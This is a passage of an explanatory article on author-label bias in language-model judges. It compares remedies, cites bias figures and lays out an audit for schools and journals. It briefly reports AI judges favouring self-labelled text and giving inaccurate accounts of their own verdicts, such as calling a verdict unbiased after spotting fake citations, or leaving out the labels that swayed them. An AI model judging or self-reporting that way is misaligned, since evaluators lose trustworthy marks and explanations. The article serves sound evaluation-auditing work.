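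Withholding the label is the best-supported remedy for label bias because it removes the cause. It is uncertain how much judges still use clues to authorship in the text itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found no clear self-preference shared by its judges in blind scoring, but calls for tests in other settings. If the judge wrote the text earlier in the same conversation, the text also has to be judged in a new conversation.

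**Averaging over both labels** sounds equivalent to blind scoring, but it needn't give the same result. Suppose one label changes the blind score by *a* and the other changes it by *b*:

average = blind score + (*a* + *b*) / 2

The average equals the blind score only if the two effects are equal and opposite. In the story-planning experiment from *Self- and Other-Labels*, they often weren't. The table shows changes from the blind score on a seven-point scale.

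| Judge | Self-label | Other-label | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.29 |

Averaging worked for Gemini, but it left DeepSeek's scores too high and Llama's too low. If the error were the same for every text, it would not change how a single judge ranks the texts, but it could change which ones reach a fixed pass mark. But label effects vary between texts. For example, averaging DeepSeek Reasoner's scores of 85% and 0% for the statement on Taiwan would give 42.5%, which does not meaningfully measure either the argument's strength or the judge's agreement.

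In its press release on Germani and Spitale's study, the University of Zurich advises running the same question with and without the source, though this advice is not a result of the study. Comparing the answers can help detect a label effect but doesn't remove it, and a single pair of runs can't distinguish the effect from noise.

Fixed rubrics limit what a judge can consider, but labels can still affect its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels*, labels changed the judges' scores even though a rubric described each end of the scale. The study had no condition without a rubric, so the effect might have been larger without one. Pombal and colleagues tested judges without labels and found about as much self-preference with yes-or-no criteria as with ordinary scoring. On subjective medical criteria, self-preference shifted models' total scores by up to 10 points.

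**Warning the judge** has reduced a related bias, toward answers with citations and academic jargon. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between plain correct answers and wrong answers with invented citations and jargon added. Warning the judges about this bias raised accuracy from 79% to 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 71% to 83% for gpt-oss-120b and from 51% to 75% for Gemma 4 26B.

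The design can't show whether the warning made the judges fairer or just made them penalise citations. The wrong answer always had the citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The equivalent mistake with author labels would be to mark down famous authors to avoid favouring them. A warning makes most sense when the clue to the source is part of the text, as a self-citation is. If the source is named only in a line of the prompt, deleting that line is simpler.

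Asking the judge to check its verdict afterwards worked less well than warning it in advance. Of the 106 questions that Opus 4.6 got wrong without help, the check corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. The model often identified a citation as fake but still described its verdict as unbiased.

**Using several judges** helps when their biases differ. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different companies reduced self-preference, but didn't eliminate it, without lowering accuracy. The reduction makes sense because each text is the work of at most one judge. Voting doesn't cancel a bias the judges share. All 13 of Haverals and Martin's models favoured the human label, so a vote among them would favour it too. The University of Zurich suggests checking results with a second model, but that model may have the same bias as the first. All four models in Germani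 and Spitale's study agreed less, on average, with statements attributed to a Chinese author.

### A short audit for a school or journal

A school or journal can measure label effects on its own texts without knowing the correct marks. For example, a school could test whether a pupil's previous grade influences the marks a model gives to essays.

1. **Choose the texts.** Take about 100 past essays, with many near the pass mark, where a small shift matters most. Remove names from the text, the headers and the filenames.
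2. **Write the labels.** Use the information that the judge would see in practice, such as "Previous grade: A" and "Previous grade: D". Keep the position and wording otherwise identical, and add a blind version.
3. **Set the limit in advance.** Decide what average difference would be too large, for example 0.3 marks out of ten.
4. **Repeat every run.** Use the same model version, instructions and settings as in real grading. Mark each essay five times under each label and ten times blind, always in a new conversation. This takes 2,000 runs.
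5. **Measure the noise.** Split each essay's ten blind marks at random into two sets of five and compare their averages. Any difference is noise, because the prompts were identical.
6. **Measure the label effect.** For each essay, subtract the average mark under one label from the average under the other. Then average these differences over all the essays.

Suppose the difference in marks averages 0.12 across essays, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 essays, the standard error is 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.22. The label probably has an effect, but it is below the school's limit of 0.3. If the interval had included that limit, the school would need more essays. More runs of the same essays would help less, because they don't show how the label affects other essays.

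The school should also look at individual results, because large effects in opposite directions can average out to a small one. It can compare how often each essay passes under each label, and check whether these differences vary more than those between the two blind sets. The largest difference among 100 essays will be partly luck, so the school should rerun the most affected essays before drawing conclusions from them. Reading the judge's explanations can't replace these checks, because such explanations often omit labels that changed the verdict.

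A journal can run the same audit with universities or author names, but the model may also recognise who wrote a blind manuscript. To find out how often it can, the journal can ask the model in a separate conversation who wrote each one. The manuscripts should be unpublished, since the model may have been trained on published papers with their authors' names, and the journal needs the authors' permission. To learn whether recognition affects the marks, the journal would also need marks from human reviewers who didn't know who wrote the manuscripts. If the model's marks exceeded the reviewers' mainly for authors it could name, removing the names from the first page would not be enough.
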